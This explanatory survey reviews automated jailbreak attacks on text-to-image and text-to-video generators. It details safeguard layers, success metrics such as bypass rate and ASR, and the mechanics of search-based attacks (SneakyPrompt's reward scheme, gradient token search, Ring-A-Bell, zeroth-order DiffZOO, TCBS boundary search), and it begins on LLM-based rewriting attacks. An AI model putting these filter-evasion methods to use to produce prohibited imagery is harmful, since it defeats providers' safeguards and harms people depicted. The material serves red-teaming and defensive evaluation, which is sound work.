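# Search-based and LLM-based jailbreak attacks on image and video generators

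## How generators are guarded and what an attack must achieve

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators produce a picture or a short clip from a written description, called a prompt. Their providers forbid some output, such as sexual images, gore or deceptive pictures of real people, and put safeguards around the model to enforce this. A jailbreak is an input that gets forbidden content out of the model despite those safeguards. Researchers build jailbreaks to find gaps in them before others do, and in recent years they have largely automated the work.

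There are two kinds of automated attack. A search-based attack changes a prompt's words or tokens (the word fragments into which a model splits text) step by step and keeps the changes that score best on a numerical objective. An LLM-based attack uses a large language model to write or rewrite the prompt in fluent language. Whether one kind is more dangerous depends a good deal on what the attacker can observe, which safeguards are in place and what the researchers count as a success.

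### From prompt to picture

Most of the image generators in the attack literature are diffusion models. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a neural network estimates the mean and variance of a slightly cleaner version, and the process draws the next version from that estimate. Without guidance, this process would produce an arbitrary picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which steers the denoising toward what the user requested.

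In many versions of Stable Diffusion, the open model family on which researchers test most attacks, the text encoder comes from CLIP. CLIP places texts and images in one numerical space, so that a caption lies close to a picture that fits it. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which has a maximum of 1. CLIP therefore turns up twice in this field, once as a part of the generators under attack and once as the researchers' measuring instrument.

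A video generator has the same parts, plus a component that handles change over time from frame to frame. Some video models take a reference picture as well as text. *RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attacks these models by altering the picture and text together.

Some current systems combine the language model and the image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation embedded in the GPT-4o model itself, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3 series. Many explanations of why attacks work rely on known weaknesses of CLIP's text encoder, and it is an open question how far these explanations apply to a system in which a much larger model interprets the prompt.

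### Where the safeguards sit

A provider can intervene before, during or after generation. The first barrier is a prompt filter, which may be a list of banned words, a classifier trained on labelled text, or a language model that assesses the intent of the whole sentence. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) notes that such filters remain common because they are convenient and need little computation. An output filter examines the finished image or video, and some also compare the picture with the text.

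The provider can also alter the generator, which sits between the two. Concept erasure weakens the generator's ability to depict a chosen subject, for instance by training it further to change its parameters. A related method, Safe Latent Diffusion, leaves the parameters unchanged and steers each denoising step away from unwanted content.

Li and colleagues write the guarded pipeline as a formula. Let $x$ be the prompt, $F$ the prompt filter, $G$ the generator and $H$ the output filter, where a filter has the value 1 if it rejects. The user receives

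$$T(x)=\begin{cases}\bot & \text{if } F(x)=1,\\ \bot & \text{if } F(x)=0 \text{ and } H(G(x))=1,\\ G(x) & \text{if } F(x)=0 \text{ and } H(G(x))=0.\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for a blocked request. Concept erasure has no separate case in the formula because it changes $G$ and never blocks anything. If a system uses concept erasure, a prompt can pass both filters and still return a harmless picture, because the generator no longer renders the erased subject well. Both filters return $\bot$ when they block, so an outsider who receives it may not know which filter was responsible.

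Commercial systems follow this plan with more layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) describes checks by a language model before a request reaches the image system. A second model, trained to reason about prompt intent and content policy, then examines all input text and images, and examines the output image before the user sees it. The first layer has changed within the year. For Images 2.0, released in April, OpenAI described it as a set of safety classifiers. OpenAI also monitors use after the fact and in some cases suspends accounts. This safeguard is outside the formula, but it matters to any attacker who needs many attempts.

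OpenAI tested the whole stack with prompts that its staff had designed to produce violations. The table shows the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind the service.

| Category of prompt | Harmless image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
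| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The results differ more in the middle columns than in the last one. Nearly all of the protection against sexual prompts comes from blocking, while most of the violent prompts produce an acceptable picture. The card does not separate refusals before generation from blocks on finished images, so the contribution of each filter is unknown. OpenAI also limits the findings to a fixed set of adversarial prompts, so they do not measure protection against an attacker who revises a prompt after every failure.

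These figures are for an earlier version of the service. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the next version on 4 November, and the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it.

OpenAI screened the prompts given to its Sora 2 video generator. It also screened the output's video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions, because a clip can violate policy in its speech as well as its images. In March 2026 the company decided to close Sora, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), was consuming significant computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gives the announced closing dates as 26 April for the web and app version and 24 September for the programming interface. On that schedule, an attack on Sora 2 is now evidence about a withdrawn product and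 at most suggestive about its successors elsewhere.

### The attacker's problem

Getting past the filters is easy if the picture does not matter, since any innocent prompt will do. Describing the forbidden picture is easy too, and a filter will probably reject the description. An attack has to find a text that avoids both failures. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, state this as a constrained optimisation:

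$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(M(p,z),\,p_h\big)\quad\text{subject to } S(p)=0.$$

Here $p_h$ is the original prohibited request, $p$ a candidate prompt, and $M(p,z)$ the image the model makes from $p$ and the random noise $z$. $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how well the image matches the prohibited request. The condition $S(p)=0$ means every filter lets the attempt through. Under this definition, a prompt that passes the filters but yields a benign or unrelated image has failed.

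Other papers set a slightly different goal. Liu and colleagues have the attacker maximise the harmfulness of the output while keeping the measured toxicity of the prompt below a threshold, but they don't require the output to resemble a particular request. Wang and colleagues likewise count a video attack as successful if an evaluator labels the video unsafe. An attacker who wanted one specific scene and got a different objectionable one would succeed under this looser standard but might fail under the rule of Wen and colleagues.

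Why should a solution exist at all? Li and colleagues point to what they call the filter-generator discrepancy. The prompt filter and the generator process the same text for different ends: the filter turns it into a verdict, the generator into instructions for a picture. They typically split the text differently and represent it with different encoders. If $A_F(x,c)$ stands for how recognisable a visual concept $c$ is to the filter in prompt $x$, and $A_G(x,c)$ for how recognisable it is to the generator, the attacker wants a changed prompt $x'$ with

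$$A_F(x',c)\ll A_F(x,c)\quad\text{and}\quad A_G(x',c)\approx A_G(x,c).$$

Neither quantity can be observed directly, so in practice an attack uses stand-ins for both. The account explains weak prompt filters well. It explains a good output filter less well, because that filter examines the picture itself, however the prompt is worded.

Several filters in a row make an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how far the sets of prompts they reject overlap. Wen and colleagues show that a change which lowers one filter's score can raise another's, for example when a less explicit text leads to a more explicit image. They also prove that the share of prompts that pass every filter and stay on target can never exceed the share that passes the strictest single condition. Less overlap between the rejected sets pushes the joint share further below that limit. Wen and colleagues argue the reverse,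 that conflicting filters reject overlapping sets and that this should push the joint share well below the limit, towards the product of the separate shares. But if two filters each pass half of all prompts, 50% pass both when the filters reject the same half, 25% when their verdicts are independent, and none when they reject opposite halves.

### What the attacker can observe

Researchers usually classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internals, including its gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the attack's objective value. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit prompts and observe responses. Wen and colleagues assume a strict form in which the attacker has a limited number of attempts and receives only a safe or unsafe signal,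 plus the image if the system returns one. Liu and colleagues add a gray-box level for attackers who can use the encoder but not the rest of the model.

Zero-query access is stricter still. The attacker sends the target nothing while building the prompt and instead optimises it on a surrogate, a public model that stands in for the target. Li and colleagues, for instance, used two public text filters as surrogates for the unknown filter and CLIP as a surrogate for the generator. Only the finished prompt goes to the target, so a provider that watches for long series of similar failed requests will not find one. However, a prompt fitted to the surrogate may not work on anything else.

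The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are not always reliable. Li and colleagues classify Prompting4Debugging, an early method for finding problematic prompts, as a white-box attack because it relies on the target's internal signals, but Wen and colleagues discuss it among the black-box attacks. It is safer to check which signals an attack used than to go by its label.

### Counting successes

The bypass rate is the share of attack prompts that pass the filters, whatever the generator then produces. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that pass and also yield prohibited content. Suppose a researcher submits 100 prompts, 60 pass, and 15 of those 60, or a quarter, produce a prohibited image. The bypass rate is 60% and the ASR is 15%.

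An attack's bypass rate must be kept separate from its success rate because the two can rank attacks differently. Li and colleagues ran several attacks against a pipeline of ShieldGemma, a prompt filter based on a language model, and Stable Diffusion 3.5. DACA, which uses a language model to break a request into less conspicuous parts, passed the filter 59.33% of the time but yielded an unsafe image for only 10.67% of requests, according to one of the study's two image classifiers. Their own search-based attack, FGD-Jail, passed the filter less often, at 49.33%, but succeeded more often, at 15.33%.

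By the same calculation, about 78% of the prompts in the OpenAI table produced an image, harmless or not. That is the bypass rate in the sense used here, and the ASR is 1.09%.

Because generation starts from random noise, one prompt can give different pictures on different attempts. ASR-1 allows a single image per prompt. ASR-4 allows four and counts the prompt as a success if at least one is prohibited, so it is normally higher. The size of the gap depends on how much the result varies between images from the same prompt. If the 15 successful prompts in the example always worked and the other 45 never did, ASR-4 would remain at 15%. If each of the 60 passing prompts had an independent one-in-four chance per image, it would rise to $0.6\times(1-0.75^4)$, or about 41%. On one of the pipelines of Li and colleagues, with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, FGD-Jail went from 42.67% to 50.00%, where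 independent chances would have produced about 73%, so success there depended far more on the prompt than on the noise. ASR-4 in one paper is not comparable with ASR-1 in another without a correction, and nobody can work out that correction from the headline figures.

Someone or something also has to decide whether an image is prohibited. This judge is usually a classifier:

- Q16 flags inappropriate visual content in general. Its name comes from question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets.
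- MHSC, the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier, has separate outputs for sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political images.
- NudeNet detects nudity and nothing else, so it would record a successful attack for violent imagery as a failure.

For video, the judge Wang and colleagues use is a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. Judges can disagree about the same images, sometimes enough to change the result of a comparison.

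A judge should also be independent of the output filter. If one classifier did both jobs with the same threshold, every image that passed the filter would count as harmless and the ASR would be zero. The six test pipelines of Li and colleagues had a prompt filter but no output filter, and the image classifiers only scored the results. Those success rates measure resistance to one safeguard and would probably fall if the pipelines also filtered images.

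A classifier's definition of an unsafe image may also differ from the provider's policy. On GPT-image-2, a model of the Images 2.0 generation, Li and colleagues measured an ASR-1 of 22.22% for FGD-Jail. OpenAI reported a rate of 1.64% for violating images from Images 2.0, the baseline in its September tests. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and the safeguards may have changed in the months between them. OpenAI may also permit some of the images that an academic classifier flags. The higher figure therefore does not refute OpenAI's, which is weak evidence of how often prompts optimised against a filter succeed.

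Two further measures describe the prompt and the image but don't determine whether an attack succeeded. CLIP similarity is the cosine defined earlier, usually between the generated image and the original request. In the tests of Li and colleagues, the averages lay between about 0.21 and 0.31, so 0.30 is a high score, not a 30% match. CLIP similarity is also a poor substitute for a judge. With the generator SDXL and the weaker of the two prompt filters, U3-Attack had the highest similarity of all, 0.312, but an ASR-1 of only 10.67% by MHSC. Attackers also use the cosine between two texts while constructing a prompt. This version tends to give much larger numbers, so the two should not appear in the same column of a table.

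Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

If a language model gave every token in a prompt a probability of one in twenty, the prompt's perplexity would be 20. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity and strings of meaningless tokens have very high perplexity, so a defender can use it as a simple test for some attack prompts. This is one reason attackers use fluent prompts.

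### The two families

The division between search-based and LLM-based attacks follows a short passage in a December 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, which covers existing attacks on text-to-image models. Search-based attacks optimise token sequences to get past safety checks, while LLM-based attacks use large language models to generate the adversarial prompts. The paper's search-based examples are SneakyPrompt, which learns from rewards which tokens avoid the filter and keep the meaning, and DiffZero, which searches for effective token combinations without gradients. Its LLM-based examples are DACA and PGJ; PGJ uses a language model to replace sensitive expressions with descriptions of things that look similar.

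An attack can meet both definitions, because one specifies a procedure, optimisation, and the other a tool, the language model. RunawayEvil itself meets both, because a reinforcement-learning agent selects the strategy and a language model writes the instructions. Wang and colleagues apply the scheme only to image generators and describe the few earlier attacks on text-to-video models under other headings. Rival schemes classify attacks by access or by the part of the system under attack.

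## Search-based attacks and the case for them

Search-based attacks differ mainly in where their scores come from. In *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate gradient-based attacks, which need a model's internals, from query-based attacks, which need only the target's responses. They give MMA-Diffusion as an example of the first kind, and SneakyPrompt and DiffZOO (which Wang and colleagues call DiffZero) as examples of the second. Their own attack, Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search (TCBS), is a recent query-based one. Ring-A-Bell fits neither category well, because it relies on a public text encoder but uses neither gradients nor the target's responses.

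| Attack | What it varies | Objective | Feedback | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | The sensitive words in a rejected prompt | Pass the filter with an image close to the original request | The target's verdict and image | The image is close enough, progress stalls, too many words have changed, or queries run out |
| MMA-Diffusion | A whole sequence of tokens | Match the embedding of the original prompt | Gradients of a text encoder | After a set number of steps |
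| Ring-A-Bell | A whole sequence of tokens | Match the original embedding with the forbidden concept added | Embeddings from a text encoder | After a set number of generations |
| DiffZOO | Which words to replace | Raise a score of the returned image | Differences between the scores of paired queries | When queries run out, at the latest |
| TCBS | Sensitive words and, less often, others | Match a reference image while passing both filters | Filter results and images | After a set number of rounds or queries |

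The tests behind these attacks used models that are now old, mainly early versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Rewards for replaced words

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) starts from a prompt that a filter has rejected and looks for the words that probably caused the rejection. It checks the prompt against a list of sensitive words and, if nothing matches, deletes each word in turn and measures how far a text classifier's score falls. It then replaces each suspect word with three tokens and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The tokens come from CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408, of which 29,127 are short enough under the default setting. A single suspect word therefore has about 25 trillion possible replacements, far too many to try them all.

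To choose among them, SneakyPrompt uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to rewards. A small neural network, the policy, assigns a probability $P(C)$ to every combination $C$ of replacement tokens and draws one. The attacker submits the resulting prompt. For query number $q$, out of a maximum of $Q$, the reward is

$$r_q=\begin{cases}s_q & \text{if the prompt passes the filter},\\[2pt] -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if the filter blocks it},\end{cases}$$

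where $s_q$ is the CLIP similarity between the returned image and the original prompt. The policy then takes one step to reduce the loss $-r_q\ln P(C)$. A positive reward makes the same combination more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. With the default limit of 60 queries, the penalty for a block grows from about 0.002 at the first query to 0.1 at the last. Even that is well below the reward for a good image, which is about 0.27.

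After five blocked prompts in a row, the program replaces one more word. The search ends when the similarity reaches 0.26. It also ends, and the program returns the best prompt it has found, when the replaced words make up 30% of the prompt, when the reward barely changes over three queries, or when the queries run out.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion with six filters, using 200 prohibited prompts that ChatGPT wrote. One filter blocked pictures of cats and dogs and had its own set of harmless prompts, so that the team could print examples without offensive images. The bypass rate averaged 96.4% and was lowest, at 78.84%, against a text classifier. The rate was 57.15% against the built-in filter of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, whose design was secret.

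These bypass rates do not establish how many of the images were prohibited, but the first version of the paper gives some indirect evidence. Yang and colleagues report an average CLIP similarity of 0.298 between the original prompts and the images those prompts produced with the filter switched off. Images from the altered prompts scored between 0.267 and 0.291 against the original prompts, depending on the filter, so they stayed close to the original request.

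The team also resubmitted the successful prompts. All of them passed text-only filters again, because the text had not changed, but only 59% to 72% passed filters that examine the image, because new random noise produced a new picture. On DALL·E 2, all the successful prompts passed again, as they would with a text filter, although the test can't rule out a more complicated arrangement.

### Gradients through a text encoder

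SneakyPrompt needs a response from the target at every step. An attacker can avoid these queries by working on the text encoder alone. If a string of unrelated tokens has nearly the same embedding as a prohibited sentence, the generator should produce nearly the same image from either.

*MMA-Diffusion* (2024), by a team that includes Yijun Yang and Ruiyuan Gao, uses this idea. The search starts from arbitrary tokens and tries to maximise the cosine similarity between their joint embedding and that of the prohibited prompt. It uses the encoder's gradients to find replacements that are likely to raise the similarity, and excludes a list of sensitive words to rule out the most obvious solutions.

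However, a gradient describes small changes to numbers, while a prompt consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. MMA-Diffusion therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then measures these candidates and keeps the best.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, solve the same problem by blending tokens. They put a few adjustable positions in front of the original prompt, and during the search each position holds a weighted average of the whole vocabulary:

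$$e_i=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\exp(v_{ik})}{\sum_{h=1}^{L}\exp(v_{ih})}\,E_k.$$

Here $e_i$ is the blend at position $i$, $L$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $E_k$ is the vector for token $k$, and $v_{ik}$ is the score of that token at that position. The fraction turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Because the scores can vary continuously, the program can adjust them using gradients. At the end it picks the token with the highest score at each position, which can lose some of the progress because a blend may fit the objective better than any single token.

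Ma and colleagues found that the optimisation tended to pick blatantly sensitive words, because those words lie closest to the prohibited concept. Prompt filters look for such words, so cosine similarity with the prohibited text can't be the whole objective. Ma and colleagues therefore suppress these words by giving them artificial gradients that lower their scores.

### Genetic search towards a concept direction

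Tsai and colleagues (2023) designed Ring-A-Bell to test concept erasure. An erased generator no longer responds properly to the usual words for a subject, but it may still respond to other points in the text encoder's space. The attack looks for tokens that reach such a point:

$$\min_{P'}\;\big\lVert f(P')-f(P)-\eta c\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $P$ is the original prompt, $P'$ is a candidate replacement, and $f$ is the text encoder, so $f(P)$ and $f(P')$ are the embeddings of the two texts. The vector $c$ is the concept direction, the way an embedding moves when the forbidden concept enters a text, and $\eta$ sets how far to move in that direction. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared coordinate differences, and $\min$ means that the search looks for the $P'$ that minimizes this sum. A perfect candidate would have the embedding $f(P)+\eta c$, which is the original prompt's embedding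 with the concept added.

Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $f(P)=(1,0)$, $c=(0,1)$ and $\eta=2$, so the target is $(1,2)$. A candidate at $(1,\,1.5)$ scores $0^2+0.5^2=0.25$. This is better than a candidate at $(0,2)$, which has the concept at full strength but has lost part of the original meaning, and scores $1^2+0^2=1$.

To find a concept direction, researchers take pairs of matching texts, one with the concept and one without, subtract the second embedding from the first, and average the differences over many pairs. The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts have in common. Ma and colleagues compute their direction this way, using pairs of opposites from ChatGPT, and add it to the original embedding with a multiplier $\lambda$, which has the same function as $\eta$. Varying $\lambda$ let them control how strongly the concept appeared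 in the images, which is good evidence that the direction corresponds to something the generator uses.

Ring-A-Bell searches for the tokens with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of token sequences and scores each with the formula above. It discards poor sequences, combines parts of good ones and replaces some tokens at random, then scores the new generation. The search needs no gradient because it only has to rank the candidates.

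The objective does not account for filters, so a candidate can have the ideal embedding and still contain a word that a prompt filter rejects, or produce an image that an output filter recognises. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' comparison of earlier attacks, which lists Ring-A-Bell as effective against concept erasure but not against text or image filters. They also fault both Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt for losing the meaning of the original prompt, though they developed a rival attack themselves.

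### Slopes from queries alone

DiffZOO, by Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), also works without the text encoder. The attacker submits prompts, scores the returned images and uses the scores to estimate the gradient. This is zeroth-order optimisation, which uses only a function's values and not its slope.

A slope is the change in a function's value divided by the change in its input. An attacker who can't calculate the slope directly can estimate it by trying nearby inputs. Suppose one adjustable number, currently 0.5, controls how likely the program is to replace a certain word. The attacker tries 0.6 and gets an image that scores 0.28, then tries 0.4 and gets one that scores 0.24. The estimated slope is $(0.28-0.24)/0.2=0.2$, which is positive, so the attacker raises the number.

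A prompt has many such numbers, and testing each separately would take two queries apiece. The usual remedy is to shift them all at once in a random direction $u$:

$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\varepsilon u)-L(\theta-\varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}\,u.$$

The list $\theta$ contains all the adjustable numbers, $L$ is the score of the resulting image, and $\varepsilon$ is a small step. The estimate $\hat g$ replaces the gradient. Two queries give the slope only along $u$, but the average over several random directions approximates the full gradient. DiffZOO keeps such continuous numbers for the positions in the prompt and converts them into specific word replacements whenever it submits a prompt.

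The method has two weaknesses when the target is an image generator. First, a difference of 0.04 may come from the random noise rather than the change of wording. Averaging over repeated images reduces this problem but takes more queries. Second, filters create flat regions. If the filter blocks both prompts of a pair and both receive the same score, the difference is zero and the attacker doesn't learn which direction to search.

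### Searching near the filter's boundary

TCBS is designed to get more information out of blocked prompts. A candidate that falls just on the blocked side of a filter's threshold may need only one more change to get through, so Liu and colleagues spend extra effort on these near misses.

Their search uses a genetic algorithm, as Ring-A-Bell's does. It keeps a population of ten prompts, replaces each sensitive token with one of the 20 tokens most similar to it in CLIP's text space, and occasionally replaces other tokens for variety. It scores each candidate by how similar its image is to a reference image, which an unprotected copy of Stable Diffusion makes from the original prompt. The candidate must also pass a prompt filter and an output filter.

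The output filter in these tests, Stable Diffusion's own Safety Checker, compares an image with 17 unsafe concepts and blocks it if any similarity $s_i$ exceeds the threshold $t_i$ for that concept. The search adds up the excesses,

$$\text{violation}=\sum_{i=1}^{17}\max(s_i-t_i,\,0),$$

so an image that passes has a violation of zero and a near miss has a small positive one. The prompt filter gives only a yes or no. Liu and colleagues treat any candidate it rejects as close to the boundary, on the grounds that only a few small replacements separate it from its parent.

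In a hypothetical round of the search, a tester has three altered versions of one prompt and can measure every image, including the one the output filter blocks.

| Candidate | Filter verdict | Similarity | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | Passes | 0.24 | 0 |
| C | Blocked by the output filter | 0.29 | 0.004 |

The search keeps B because it has a higher similarity than A and the filter would block C's image. But C's image is the closest of the three and only just exceeds the filter's limits. TCBS gives a second round of replacements to any candidate whose violation is below 0.01 and whose similarity is at most 0.05 below the best so far. C meets both conditions. If one of its new versions passes the filter with a similarity of 0.27, the search keeps that version instead of B.

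After the same failure, SneakyPrompt would move away from the region around C, which TCBS would explore further. The attacker would receive no image and so would never learn that C scored 0.29. If C were the 30th of 60 queries, its reward would be $-30/600=-0.05$, and the policy would become less likely to propose those tokens again.

This advantage depends on unusually detailed feedback, a violation score that shows how narrowly an image failed the filter. Liu and colleagues call their attack black-box, but they had this score because the Safety Checker is public. A service that returns only a black image or an error message doesn't reveal it. Against an unknown filter, an attacker would have to substitute a public one and hope that the two have similar boundaries.

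On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 200 prompts and both filters in place, TCBS reached an ASR-1 (the share of prompts that produced a prohibited image at the first attempt) of 22.0% and an ASR-4 of 52.5%, with Q16 as the judge. These figures, which appear in the paper's summary, come from the easier of two tests. Its prompt filter was Detoxify, which let through 96% of a comparison set of human-written prompts created without search. With a stricter text classifier in its place, the rates were 13.5% and 29.5% with Q16 as the judge, and 10.0% and 17.5% with the second judge, MHSC.

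### The case for search

A search-based attack has a written objective, so a tester can remove one part, rerun the attack and measure the difference. Liu and colleagues did this with the two filters that TCBS uses. The prompt filter was the stricter text classifier, and the judge was Q16.

| Filters consulted during the search | Prompts past the prompt filter | ASR-1 | ASR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.0% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
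| Output filter only | 24.5% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Prompt filter only | 38.5% | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| Both | 45.0% | 13.5% | 29.5% |

Feedback from the output filter raised ASR-4 by one percentage point on its own, and by six when the search also used the prompt filter. This is probably because getting past the output filter is of little use if the prompt filter has already blocked the prompt. For defenders, the table suggests that this attacker gained more from information about the prompt filter than about the output filter. This would be much harder to learn from handwritten prompts, because nobody can remove one consideration from a person's judgement and leave the rest unchanged.

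A filter's scores also show how narrowly it failed. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues give the average scores that five filters assigned before and after the attack, where anything above 0.5 counts as unsafe. The text classifier's score fell from 0.976 to 0.482, and those of two image classifiers fell from 0.791 to 0.411 and from 0.885 to 0.473. Only the word list's score fell all the way from 1 to 0. Against the learned filters, the search stopped soon after the score fell below 0.5. A developer could conclude that a slightly lower threshold would have caught many of these prompts, though it would also have blocked more innocent ones, and a new search could adapt to it.

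Proponents can also point to repeatability. A human tester learns from the first filter and brings that experience to the second, so a difference between the two results partly reflects the tester. A program can start every run from the same settings and prompts, which makes it suitable for comparing filters or checking whether an update has improved one. Other teams can run it too. Liu and colleagues reran SneakyPrompt and several other published attacks on their own prompts with a common limit on queries, although one attack, HTS-Attack, ran far too slowly on the new data until they changed one of its settings.

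Yang and colleagues concluded from tests of six filters that larger filters resist the attack better on every measure. Their figures don't fully support this. The largest filter, a text classifier with 67 million parameters, had the lowest bypass rate, but the attack needed slightly more queries against an image filter about 300 times smaller. The filters also differed in what they examined and in their training, so size is only one possible explanation for the results.

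The argument I find in these papers with the greatest practical weight concerns failures that people would not think of.

A human tester looks for wording that makes sense to a reader, such as euphemisms and indirect descriptions, while a search can replace a sensitive word with tokens that have no apparent connection to it and keep them because the generator produces the intended picture. On DALL·E 2, Yang and colleagues found that two published sets of hand-made prompts never succeeded, nor did two of three earlier methods for deceiving text classifiers. The third method succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 57.15% for SneakyPrompt.

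That comparison probably overstates the search's advantage. The hand-made prompts were written for Stable Diffusion, so their failure on DALL·E 2 is weak evidence of what a person could achieve by working on DALL·E 2 directly. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, choosing tokens at random also reached a one-time bypass rate of 100%, although it needed about a hundred times as many queries as reinforcement learning. The weak spots were evidently common, and reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of queries needed to find them.

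### Whether the prompts overfit

Critics can object that a search exploits quirks of the model that supplies its feedback. Tokens that produce the intended embedding in one text encoder may produce a meaningless one in another. Even a long list of successful prompts would then be evidence about a single surrogate model, with little bearing on image generators in general. The objection applies most directly to MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, which take all their feedback from a text encoder.

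SneakyPrompt uses a local encoder to compare images with the original request. Yang and colleagues ran the attack once with the same encoder as the target and once with a different one. The one-time bypass rate was 100% in both cases. When they resubmitted the prompts, 68.87% passed with the matching encoder and 69.35% with the other. The choice of encoder therefore hardly affected the bypass rate, though the matching encoder produced images somewhat closer to those of the original prompts.

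This answers the objection for SneakyPrompt but not for every search. SneakyPrompt gets its filter results and images from the real target and uses the surrogate only to help score them, so a poor surrogate hurts it less than it would an attack that never queries the target. DALL·E 2 is a somewhat harder test, because its encoder was a private CLIP-family model and the attackers used a smaller public one. The lower bypass rate on DALL·E 2 could be due to the encoder, the filter or both.

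Liu and colleagues tested whether prompts work on a new generator without further search. They submitted the TCBS prompts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to SafeGen, a generator trained to suppress unsafe images, and to a version of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), with the filters still in place.

| Generator | ASR-4, judged by Q16 | ASR-4, judged by MHSC |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29.5% | 17.5% |
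| SafeGen | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| SLD | 9.0% | 17.0% |

When the prompts were moved to SLD, the attack kept less than a third of its success rate as measured by Q16, but nearly all of it as measured by MHSC, so whether the prompts appear to overfit depends on the classifier. Even a clear drop could mean either that the prompts suited only the first model or that the second has better protection. Both safer generators also build on Stable Diffusion, so the test covers only transfer between closely related models.

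The same team also tried 30 prompts on DALL·E 3, a commercial system with unknown safeguards. On the first attempt, 17 of the 30 produced an image that Q16 classified as prohibited, a higher rate than on the model for which the search had optimised them. This is evidence against severe overfitting. But 10 of 30 human-written prompts on similar subjects also succeeded, so some of the success reflects what DALL·E 3 would generate without a search. The search's advantage was seven prompts, in a small sample where the two sets of prompts made different requests.

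Ma and colleagues attack targets that differ more from the surrogate. Their attack optimises on a text encoder alone, and they show prohibited images from four online services, including PIXART-α, whose text encoder comes from the T5 family of language models rather than from CLIP. These examples show that a prompt can transfer between families of encoders, but not how often it does. Li and colleagues optimised FGD-Jail on surrogates alone, and 22.22% of its prompts succeeded on GPT-image-2. Its two surrogate filters may have helped, because a prompt that has to pass both can't depend on a peculiarity of one.

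Overfitting therefore seems to be a partial limitation. Prompts often keep some of their effect on other models, though how much varies with the target and the judge. A search that queries its target can instead overfit to that target's filter. Yang and colleagues note that their prompts can be reused against a text filter only until someone updates it.

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) grants that SneakyPrompt performs well but objects that token-level changes often introduce unnatural features, which make a prompt easier to detect. Yang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They added a filter that rejects any prompt with non-English words and limited the search to the 10,000 most common English words. The one-time bypass rate fell from 78.84% to 73.61% against the text classifier and was 100% against the other five filters on Stable Diffusion. Restricting the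 vocabulary removes nonsense words, but common words in an unlikely order can still have high perplexity.

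## LLM-based attacks and the case for them

A large language model writes fluent text by default, so an attacker who uses one doesn't have to remove nonsense tokens afterwards, as they might with a search. The difficulty is instead getting the generator to produce the prohibited picture, since an ordinary-looking prompt may not do so.

The simpler LLM-based attacks use an off-the-shelf model that follows fixed instructions. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023) introduced the Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), which describes a scene in separate parts. *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Perception-Guided Jailbreak (PGJ), which substitutes descriptions of things that look alike. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker trains a model for the task. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image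 Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, PromptTune, and *Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another.

| Attack | What the model receives | What it returns | What it learns from | How its developers judge success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | The prohibited prompt and instructions for three steps | A long description built from separate parts | Nothing | Bypass rate, with image similarity measured separately |
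| PGJ | The prohibited prompt and instructions for two steps | The same prompt with some words replaced | Nothing | Bypass rate, with image similarity measured separately |
| PromptTune | The prohibited prompt and a standing instruction | One rewritten prompt | Pairs of better and worse rewrites (the untuned version skips this) | Bypass rate against filters, image similarity against altered generators |
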